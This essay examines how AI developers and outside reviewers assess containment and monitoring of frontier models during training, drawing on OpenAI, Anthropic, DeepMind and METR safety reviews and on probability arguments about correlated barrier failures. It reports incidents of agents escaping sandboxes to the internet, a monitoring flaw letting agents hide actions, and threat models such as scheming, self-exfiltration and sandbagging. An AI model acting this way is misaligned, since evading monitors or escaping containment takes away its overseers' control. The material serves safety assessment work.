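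OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a statement of 28 September 2026. It now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, this would be a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

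Containment is one of the three technical subjects that such a case should cover, along with alignment training and monitoring. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI recommends repeated red-teaming of the sandbox, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every service the model could interact with during training. After a safety analysis, partly trained versions of the model should be among the attackers. Developers should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

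卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that identifies weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board's safety committee should have access to the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check that the claims are true. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

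If every reviewer has a veto, the most worried one decides. The expert in the earlier example who put a sandbox's chance of failure at 40% could have stopped the run even if the other four had approved it. This rule is sensible when a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal. But it doesn't set how much risk is too much, so two reviewers with identical estimates could still vote differently.

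One of the reviewers also has a stake in the outcome. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it also means that a head of research may be judging a case they are accountable for. That makes the dissenting report more important, although its author works for the same company.

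OpenAI was still implementing these rules when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the rules would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but did not know whether they would be enough.

### Who let training resume

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. It had paused the training for 11 days after the September incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI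 fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down.

OpenAI then concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a narrower claim than saying that the sandbox is secure, because there could still be routes that take real effort to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The conclusion may well be a reasonable basis for training, but it depends on the monitors as much as on the sandbox.

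Neither The Tribune's report nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) names the person or committee that approved the restart. The September guidelines identify three leaders who should be able to veto a run, but don't show whether they reviewed this one under the new procedure. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves it unclear which decisions these bodies see. As of late 2026, an outsider can therefore list the people with some authority over a restart, but cannot tell which of them used it on 1 October.

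### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a long argument about the risk and gives its verdict in words. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the company produced the first of these reports, a pilot on whether Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Bowman calls it the first safety case from a leading developer to address loss of control through misalignment. But the company named it a "risk report" because "safety case" implies, in other industries, rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

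The team originally planned to argue, largely independently, that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing it, and that staff would notice and intervene if it tried. If each argument had been strong by itself, the conclusion could have held even if two of them failed, but none was that strong. Without monitoring, current models could already do "quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context made a model depart from its normal behaviour. He also thought that no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to make the third argument compelling.

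Instead, the team described nine representative pathways to catastrophe, each built around the first critical act a model would have to take. One was self-exfiltration, in which a model steals its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Others were tampering with safety research and sabotaging decisions in government. The team then defended a few dozen small claims about the model's alignment and the company's safeguards, and used them to argue, in a couple of pages per pathway, that the risk was low. This structure can accommodate evidence of uneven quality, but the argument does not cover any important pathway that was left off the list and behaves differently from the nine on it.

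Most of the final months went into finding out what would happen if a model misbehaved: who would see it, whom they would tell, whether anyone would be paged at night, and how fast they would respond. This took conversations with hundreds of people and turned up a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the pathways depended on it. An expert who judged containment from a diagram of the sandbox would probably have missed this problem.

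Two groups checked the result. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, received an extended, unredacted version of the report and could ask many parts of the company for information. It took several attempts to settle what METR should see and how it should ask for it. Both groups disagreed with some details or framings but accepted that the risk was very low. METR carried out at least one further review in 2026.

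Their agreement deserves some weight, since each group was free to object and did so on smaller points. But both relied heavily on information from Anthropic, and neither could observe how often Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic had overlooked a weakness and none of its staff mentioned it, all three groups could have missed it.

The process took about six months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report in the autumn, so people had been using the model for months before the finding that the risk was very low was published. Bowman wanted later reports to be faster and thought they could build on this one. Anthropic also committed to a risk report for every future model that advances the frontier. The exercise identified security fixes and research that would strengthen the next report, including a fix for the permissions problem, which Bowman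 said the company should address.

Later reports kept the verbal grades. Anthropic judged the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be "very low" in July 2026, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 to be "low" in September. The change shows that the company had become less confident, but not by how much. "Very low" could mean 1 in 100,000 to one reader and 1 in 200 to another. The grades are also nearly impossible to check against outcomes, since a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with both.

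### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case concerns scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its logic is simple. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. In symbols, with $H$ for the ability to cause severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness:

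$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{so } \lnot H.$$

If the model lacks either ability, it cannot cause the harm. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reviewer who disagrees has to dispute the premises or the meaning of the terms.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review conducted for the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They relied on published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

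The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It breaks a case into claims, the arguments that connect them, and the supporting evidence. Reviewers then search each step for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. To avoid groupthink, team members wrote down their own concerns before discussing them, as in the IDEA protocol. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' tendency to look for evidence in their own favour, so their findings list objections rather than estimate the risk.

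Many of the objections concern definitions. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. An expert might judge the same barriers adequate for a small research team but inadequate for the whole company.

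The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to create abilities that the case relies on the model not having. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

The premise most relevant to containment is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from it that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled the evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph on how oversight has generally stopped employees from sabotaging their company. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated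 at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, people caused the damage without needing to hide anything, because they had access to an important system and ordinary controls failed to stop the mistake.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case is about deliberate scheming, so DeepMind could reply that a model which causes harm by mistake is outside the case's scope. But a scheming model could make one harmful change that looks like a mistake, and would not necessarily need exceptional stealth to do it.

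The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave the same two grades to the corresponding claims about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence by estimating how much more probable each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found this instructive, but the numbers were so subjective that the paper reports verbal grades in its main text.

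DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but argued that the case would hold in the near future. It did not measure the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision, though they considered it unusually explicit and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had produced it only as research. They do not report any changes DeepMind made in response.

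The difference in access affected what the two outside reviews could find. METR could ask Anthropic's staff what would happen after an alert. Barrett and colleagues had to build their own model of the system and how it might cause harm. They note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misaligned behaviour. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued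 them never left the building.

METR found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR also estimated that only 75 to 94% of the traffic from agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence that breaches are rare. If misbehaviour is spread evenly over the traffic and monitors catch 90% of the misbehaviour in eligible traffic, they catch between 68 and 85% of all misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the breach rate after $n$ clean runs would then rise from $3/n$ to between about $3.5/n$ and $4.4/n$. This correction is modest, but misbehaviour may not be spread evenly, because a model trying to avoid detection would favour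 the unmonitored traffic.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and said that the findings had helped strengthen those safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit, so their coverage estimate may have been out of date by the time they published on 22 October.

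The public also saw much less than OpenAI did. The evaluators gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They expect more transparency in future. For a pilot, these terms may have been reasonable in exchange for access that few outsiders had ever had, but they leave readers unable to tell whether the summary includes the most serious findings.

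In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Companies worry that an evaluator who works inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to a rival. Independent evaluation also relies on very few organisations. METR proposed the type of safety policy that OpenAI's approach draws on, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and took part in the OpenAI pilot. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, several apparently separate reviews could all miss it.

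### What companies must do and what they have promised

The laws that currently apply to OpenAI mostly require it to document and publish its procedures. Its Frontier Governance Framework serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and as a public summary of the one required by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it decides at least every six months whether the published report needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

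The framework gives outside experts no fixed role. OpenAI "may" ask for their input, and its written justifications draw on their recommendations "as available and appropriate". A second board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, has some formal responsibility because it oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The EU code goes further on outside experts. Under it, companies are expected to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. These evaluations concern a model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies more than how well a training sandbox contains it.

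The 2025 versions of two California bills addressed who may act as an assessor. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would help people find auditors and complain about them, but it would not ensure that auditors are good at predicting whether a sandbox will contain an AI system.

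National commitments in the United States are voluntary. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported, but no court can enforce it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. A shared standard could give auditors an agreed definition of adequate containment to check against.

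Only some of these arrangements involve a direct examination of the barriers:

| Assessment | What the assessors examine | Do they examine the barriers themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk tiers | Capabilities, and a written justification | Barely |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Alignment training, containment and monitoring | Yes, by red-teaming |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Nine pathways to catastrophe | Partly: staff traced alerts, responses and permissions |
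| METR's review of that report | The argument and the facts behind it | Partly, through questions to staff |
| Barrett and colleagues' review | The logic and evidence of a case about capabilities | No |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Coverage and weaknesses of monitoring | Yes, but only the monitoring |
| OpenAI's legal reporting | Procedures, capabilities and safeguards | Mostly on paper |

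None of these assessors appears to publish a scored record of past verdicts, so readers cannot check how often containment judged adequate later failed. Assessors could already score some of their judgements. For example, before OpenAI's agents attacked its research environments during the pause, each senior reviewer could have privately written down the probability that an agent would reach the live internet. The agents did reach it, so a reviewer who had written 5% would have had some reason to doubt their judgement before deciding whether to let training resume.

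## What probability theory says about a judgement of adequacy

When a reviewer puts the chance that a sandbox will fail at 5%, that figure has to be consistent with how sure she is of each step in the argument that it will hold, how likely she thinks the argument is to contain a mistake, and how often she expects the developer to run the system. Probability theory can show that a figure is lower than the evidence supports, but not whether the sandbox will hold.

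### Confidence shrinks along an argument

A safety case often depends on many claims that all have to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects confidence, using a small fragment of a case about cyber misuse. The fragment argues that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five more, and someone to take the system offline within another one. Each of these three claims depends on some evidence and on a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. That makes six parts, and a seventh, also a side-claim, supports the step from the three claims to the conclusion.

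There are two simple ways to combine the expert's confidence in the parts, $p_1$ to $p_7$. The product rule multiplies them:

$$P(\text{conclusion}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7.$$

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a part is one minus the confidence in it, and gives a lower bound:

$$P(\text{conclusion}) \geq 1 - \big[(1-p_1) + (1-p_2) + \dots + (1-p_7)\big].$$

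If an expert is 95% sure of each part, her confidence in the conclusion should be about 70% under the product rule and at least 65% under the sum of doubts. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, she would have to be about 99.3% sure of each part under either rule. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult for any claim in the fragment, which is only a small part of a full safety case. The rougher figures they made up for illustration, such as 60% for the evidence on detection, gave about 20% under the product rule and zero under the sum of doubts.

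The product rule assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change the expert's confidence in the others. This is doubtful even in the fragment, because detection, revision and shutdown may all depend on the same team and budget. A team that does one of these well would probably do the others well too, and this kind of dependence makes the product too low. If all seven parts were always true or false together, 95% confidence in each would mean 95% confidence in the whole.

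Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but the rule holds without it. However the parts are related, the chance that at least one is wrong is never more than the sum of the chances that each is wrong. An expert who is 95% sure of each of seven parts, but doesn't know how they are related, can conclude only that the chance that all seven are true is between 65% and 95%.

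The two researchers who proposed these rules for safety cases no longer recommend them for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, object that the rules give very low confidence for almost any full argument and largely ignore its structure. A team that adds a well-supported claim to be thorough will see its score fall. Under their new method, an assessor first decides how the parts of an argument relate and then chooses the calculation. They illustrate the difference with three parts, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

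| How the three parts support the conclusion | Calculation | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---:|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All are needed, and success in one makes the next more likely | Product of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of dangers | Average | 85% |
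| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest of the three | 90% |
| All cover the same dangers by independent means | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can thus lead to any figure from 55% to 99.7%, so an assessor who reports only the final figure leaves out the judgement that affected it most. Reaching 76% also requires estimating how likely each of the two later parts is once the earlier ones have succeeded. For the seven-day fragment, however, Bloomfield and Rushby find that the product is exactly right. The estimate for taking the system offline is already conditional on staff having detected the attack and revised the case, so the product does not require independence.

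Their method can still give strange results. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident in a claim about software based on testing alone, and 90% confident based on an automated analysis of the code alone. If the two are independent, her combined confidence is 99.5%. But she is only 90% sure that they are, so the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. This is lower than her confidence from testing alone, even though the extra evidence should not make the claim less likely. If the analysis adds nothing when the two are not independent, her confidence in that case is still 95%, and the weighted average of the two cases is about 99%.

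### The argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety case depends on 36 independent claims and an expert is 99% sure of each. She should be only about 70% sure that they are all true. The remaining 30% or so is the chance that at least one claim is false, which is different from the chance of a breach, because a sandbox may hold even if the argument for it is flawed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that keeps the two apart. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument is sound. Then

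$$P(\text{failure}) = s \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid \text{sound}) + (1-s) \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flawed}).$$

A safety report usually provides only $P(\text{failure} \mid \text{sound})$, the chance of failure if its reasoning is correct. Suppose a report puts the chance that a sandbox fails within a year at one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the sandbox has a 10% chance of failing. The total is

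$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.10 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the developer spent another year improving the sandbox until the same argument gave one in a billion, the total would hardly change.

The 1% assumption is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals apply, and studies finding that hospital staff make dosing errors about 1 to 2% of the time. We can't infer much about sandboxes from either rate. Retraction rates probably understate serious flaws, since someone has to notice a flaw before a paper is retracted, while people who write safety reports have more time to check their calculations than hospital nurses do.

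Their main example is closer to a safety case. In 1999, physicists estimated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of $P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flawed})$.

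Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. For a sandbox, the theory might be that AI systems of this kind do not hide their abilities during tests. The model would include the network diagram and the list of escape routes the engineers considered, and the calculation would combine the failure rates of the barriers. The calculation is the easiest to check, but checking it would not reveal an escape route missing from the engineers' list. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a mistake of that kind at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. In 2008 an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

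The weakest input is the chance of failure given a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the sandbox example, lowering it from 10% to 1% would reduce the total to about 1 in 10,000, and raising it to 50% would increase the total to 1 in 200. The formula is more useful for working backwards from a target risk. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a tolerance of 1 in 10 million per year. If a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument was flawed, meeting that tolerance would require that at most 1 in 10,000 arguments of that quality be flawed. A developer who claims to meet the tolerance is therefore claiming to reason that reliably, and nothing in AI safety so far suggests that anyone does.

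For most estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the report overstated the risk, but an estimate of one in a million leaves far more room for the truth to be above it than below. For an expert who was 99.9999% sure of a breach, the correction would lower the estimate. A small chance of a flaw makes little difference to a moderate estimate such as 10%. The correction matters most for extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure is a far better estimate of the risk if the physicist's argument is sound than of the actual risk.

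Another worry is that the formula would prohibit everything, because no argument is certain to be sound, not even the argument that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as risky. A capable AI agent with access to tools is not like a pencil in this respect. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion and their method would raise that to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong.

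A developer can reduce the second term by finding another argument for the same conclusion. In the sandbox example, suppose the second argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the first, and that either argument, if sound, would establish the risk of one in a million. Both would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. But if both arguments relied on the same network diagram, and the second was flawed in half the cases where the first was, the total risk would only halve, to about 1 in 2,000.

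### Barriers that fail together

The same problem affects the barriers themselves. Developers use several because they do not fully trust any one of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety measures that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the measures add no protection.

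Real barriers are somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent, but even an unlikely common cause can account for most of the chance that they fail together. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a configuration error that disables both, the chance that both fail is slightly above 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times higher. Improving either barrier would hardly help, because nearly all of that risk comes from the shared configuration.

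Barriers can also fail together without a shared component, simply because the same situations are difficult for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies an older model of this, by Eckhardt and Lee, to AI systems that write software and check it for flaws. In terms of containment, let $b(x)$ be the chance that the sandbox fails in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the monitor misses the failure. Averaged over all situations, the chance of an undetected breach is

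$$E[b\,t] = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

An assessor who multiplies the two average failure rates gets the first term on the right. The covariance is positive if the sandbox and the monitor tend to be weak in the same situations.

For example, suppose that there are two barriers and 90% of tasks are routine. Each barrier fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and on 10% of the remaining, unusual tasks. Each barrier's average failure rate is 1.09%, and multiplying the averages gives an undetected breach in 1 run out of about 8,400. The true rate is about 1 in 1,000, more than eight times as high, even though the barriers fail independently within each type of task. An assessor who tested the barriers separately and multiplied the results would therefore underestimate the breach rate, even with both averages right.

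*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls the ratio of actual joint failures to those expected under independence the coincident-failure ratio. The paper's particular concern is AI models that build and check the same software, since they share assumptions about what counts as difficult. A monitor based on a model closely related to the one it watches would raise the same concern. The ratio can be below 1 if designers choose barriers that are strong in different situations. A developer could measure it by planting violations as drills and counting how often the sandbox and the monitor both fail. But if joint failures are very rare, thousands of drills may produce none.

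There is little direct evidence on how far AI safeguards share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques shared many of these conditions. Their analysis was theoretical and concerned training and design methods more than barriers, but it is still relevant to Anthropic's original plan to make separate arguments in its risk report about the model's capabilities, its intentions and the company's monitoring. A model capable enough to invalidate the first argument would probably also be better at hiding its intentions and avoiding the monitors, so the three arguments would have been less independent than they looked.

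### Small risks over many runs

Small probabilities also add up over repeated runs. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 1% after 1,000 runs, 10% after 10,000 and 63% after 100,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 100,000 runs, the developer would need a breach rate of about 1 in 10 million per run, and an undetected flaw in the argument for that rate can easily make the true rate much higher.

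Whether the 63% is right depends on what the expert meant by 1 in 100,000. She may think that every run carries the same small, independent risk, in which case the 63% is right. Or she may think that the sandbox is probably sound, but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would let the system out in 1 run in 10,000. Both views imply an average risk of 1 in 100,000 per run, and so one expected breach in 100,000 runs. But on the second view, the chance of any breach is about 10%, and if the flaw exists, the developer should expect about ten breaches. Correlation between runs therefore makes a year without any breach more likely and a bad year worse, unlike correlation between barriers, which makes an undetected breach more likely.

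The two views also differ in how much a clean record should change the expert's estimate. If she is certain of the lottery-ticket rate, 10,000 clean runs give her no reason to change it. On the second view, they should lower her estimate that the flaw exists from 10% to about 4%, at least until the developer installs a more capable model. An organiser who wants a usable answer should therefore ask for the chance of a breach both per run and over the whole period, and ask the expert to explain any difference between them.

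### How many cases expose a bad judge

People could avoid some of these difficulties by trusting judges with a good record. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If 19 in 20 of the days she forecast as sunny were sunny, people can be 95% confident in her next sunny forecast, provided her past record is a guide to the future. But a forecaster learns the result every day, while someone who judges sandboxes may get only a few results a year.

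Suppose a judge gives every sandbox she approves a 1% chance of failing within a year, but 5% of them fail. A scorer can compare how probable her record is at each rate. Each failure is five times as probable at a rate of 5% as at 1%, and each sandbox that holds is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, times as probable. Multiplying these factors over all the cases gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 means that the record is 20 times as probable if the true rate is 5% as if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought the odds were 10 to 1 in the judge's favour would then think they were 2 to 1 against her.

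It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby use the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, known as Good's measure, to judge how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If 5% of the sandboxes really fail, each case adds on average

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.0413.$$

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes an average of $3.00/0.0413$, or about 73 resolved cases, but luck matters a great deal. After exactly 73 cases, the ratio reaches 20 only if there have been at least four failures, and the chance of that is only about 50%. After 150 cases, the chance of having reached a ratio of 20 is about 77%.

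The number of cases depends heavily on how wrong the judge is:

| Claimed failure rate | True failure rate | Average number of cases for a ratio of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 20% | 7 |
| 1% | 5% | 73 |
| 1% | 2% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 2,100 |

Scoring can expose a very poor judge fairly quickly, which is a good reason to start keeping records now. But a judge could misestimate the probability of the rare failures that matter most by a factor of ten for her whole career, and no one would be able to show it.

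These numbers are also optimistic because they assume that the cases are independent and that the scorer learns every result. Ten sandboxes that share one company's network would provide much less information than ten separate ones. If monitors missed half of all failures and the scorer didn't know it, a true rate of 5% would look like 2.5%, and the average number of cases needed would rise from 73 to about 370. The calculation also assumes that the judge's skill is constant. At one verdict a month, 73 cases take six years, and a verdict on a 2026 model may be weak evidence of her skill with 2032 models.

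Ord and colleagues suggest a partial solution, similar to the use of seed questions. If a method for estimating rare disasters also predicts smaller, more common ones, people can check those predictions instead. A containment judge might collect 73 such results in a few months. They would show whether she understands individual barriers, but the scorer would still have to assume something about how often the barriers fail together.

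### Checklists rest on judgement too

Many specialists would rather not use such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that few of the safety practitioners surveyed or interviewed showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods, and that some doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Feakins and colleagues found that most analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative. They point to methods from other industries that do not require a probability for the whole argument, such as the safety integrity level, a grade that sets how much risk reduction a system needs, and the British rule that developers should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

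These methods rely on the same kind of judgement. Someone has to assess the risk before choosing an integrity level. A developer who stops adding precautions because the cost would be grossly disproportionate must have some idea how much each precaution would reduce the risk. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) observes that qualitative ways of assessing confidence typically rely on experts to look for defeaters and decide whether the answers to them are good enough. Tests also require someone to judge whether the test conditions resemble real use.

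Counting doubts instead of estimating probabilities does not avoid the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports confidence as the number of doubts, or "defeaters", that a team has resolved out of the number it has found, such as 48 out of 50. This count is easy to check, but the method does not specify how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the two that remain could be trivial or could invalidate the whole case.

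A manager who has to decide whether to start a run cannot wait for objective frequencies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. Stating the probability at least lets other people see what the expert believes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. If the assessment had given a number, they could have argued about it before the invasion.

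A number can also mislead, especially if managers treat it as a measurement and stop listening to engineers who are worried but cannot quantify why. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, report that the extra effort is one barrier to using quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues, who tried a panel of language models as a source of probabilities, still found it hard to put credible numbers on a safety case, but thought that the attempt could improve the case itself. That seems a better reason to ask for probabilities than the hope of getting precise ones, because a reviewer who has to choose between 1% and 10% for the chance that her argument is flawed will probably go back and check evidence such as the network diagram.

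## Experiments on bias in expert estimates of failure

A reviewer who has rechecked the network diagram can still give an estimate that is wrong in a predictable direction. Psychologists test for such errors in two ways. They ask professionals to estimate a quantity and then measure it, or they give two groups the same case, vary a detail that should not matter, such as who appears to be paying the expert, and compare the answers. The best-known experiments were on engineers, mechanics and forensic psychologists. Applying the results to AI containment assumes that the people who judge it think in much the same way as those professionals.

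### Ranges that are too narrow

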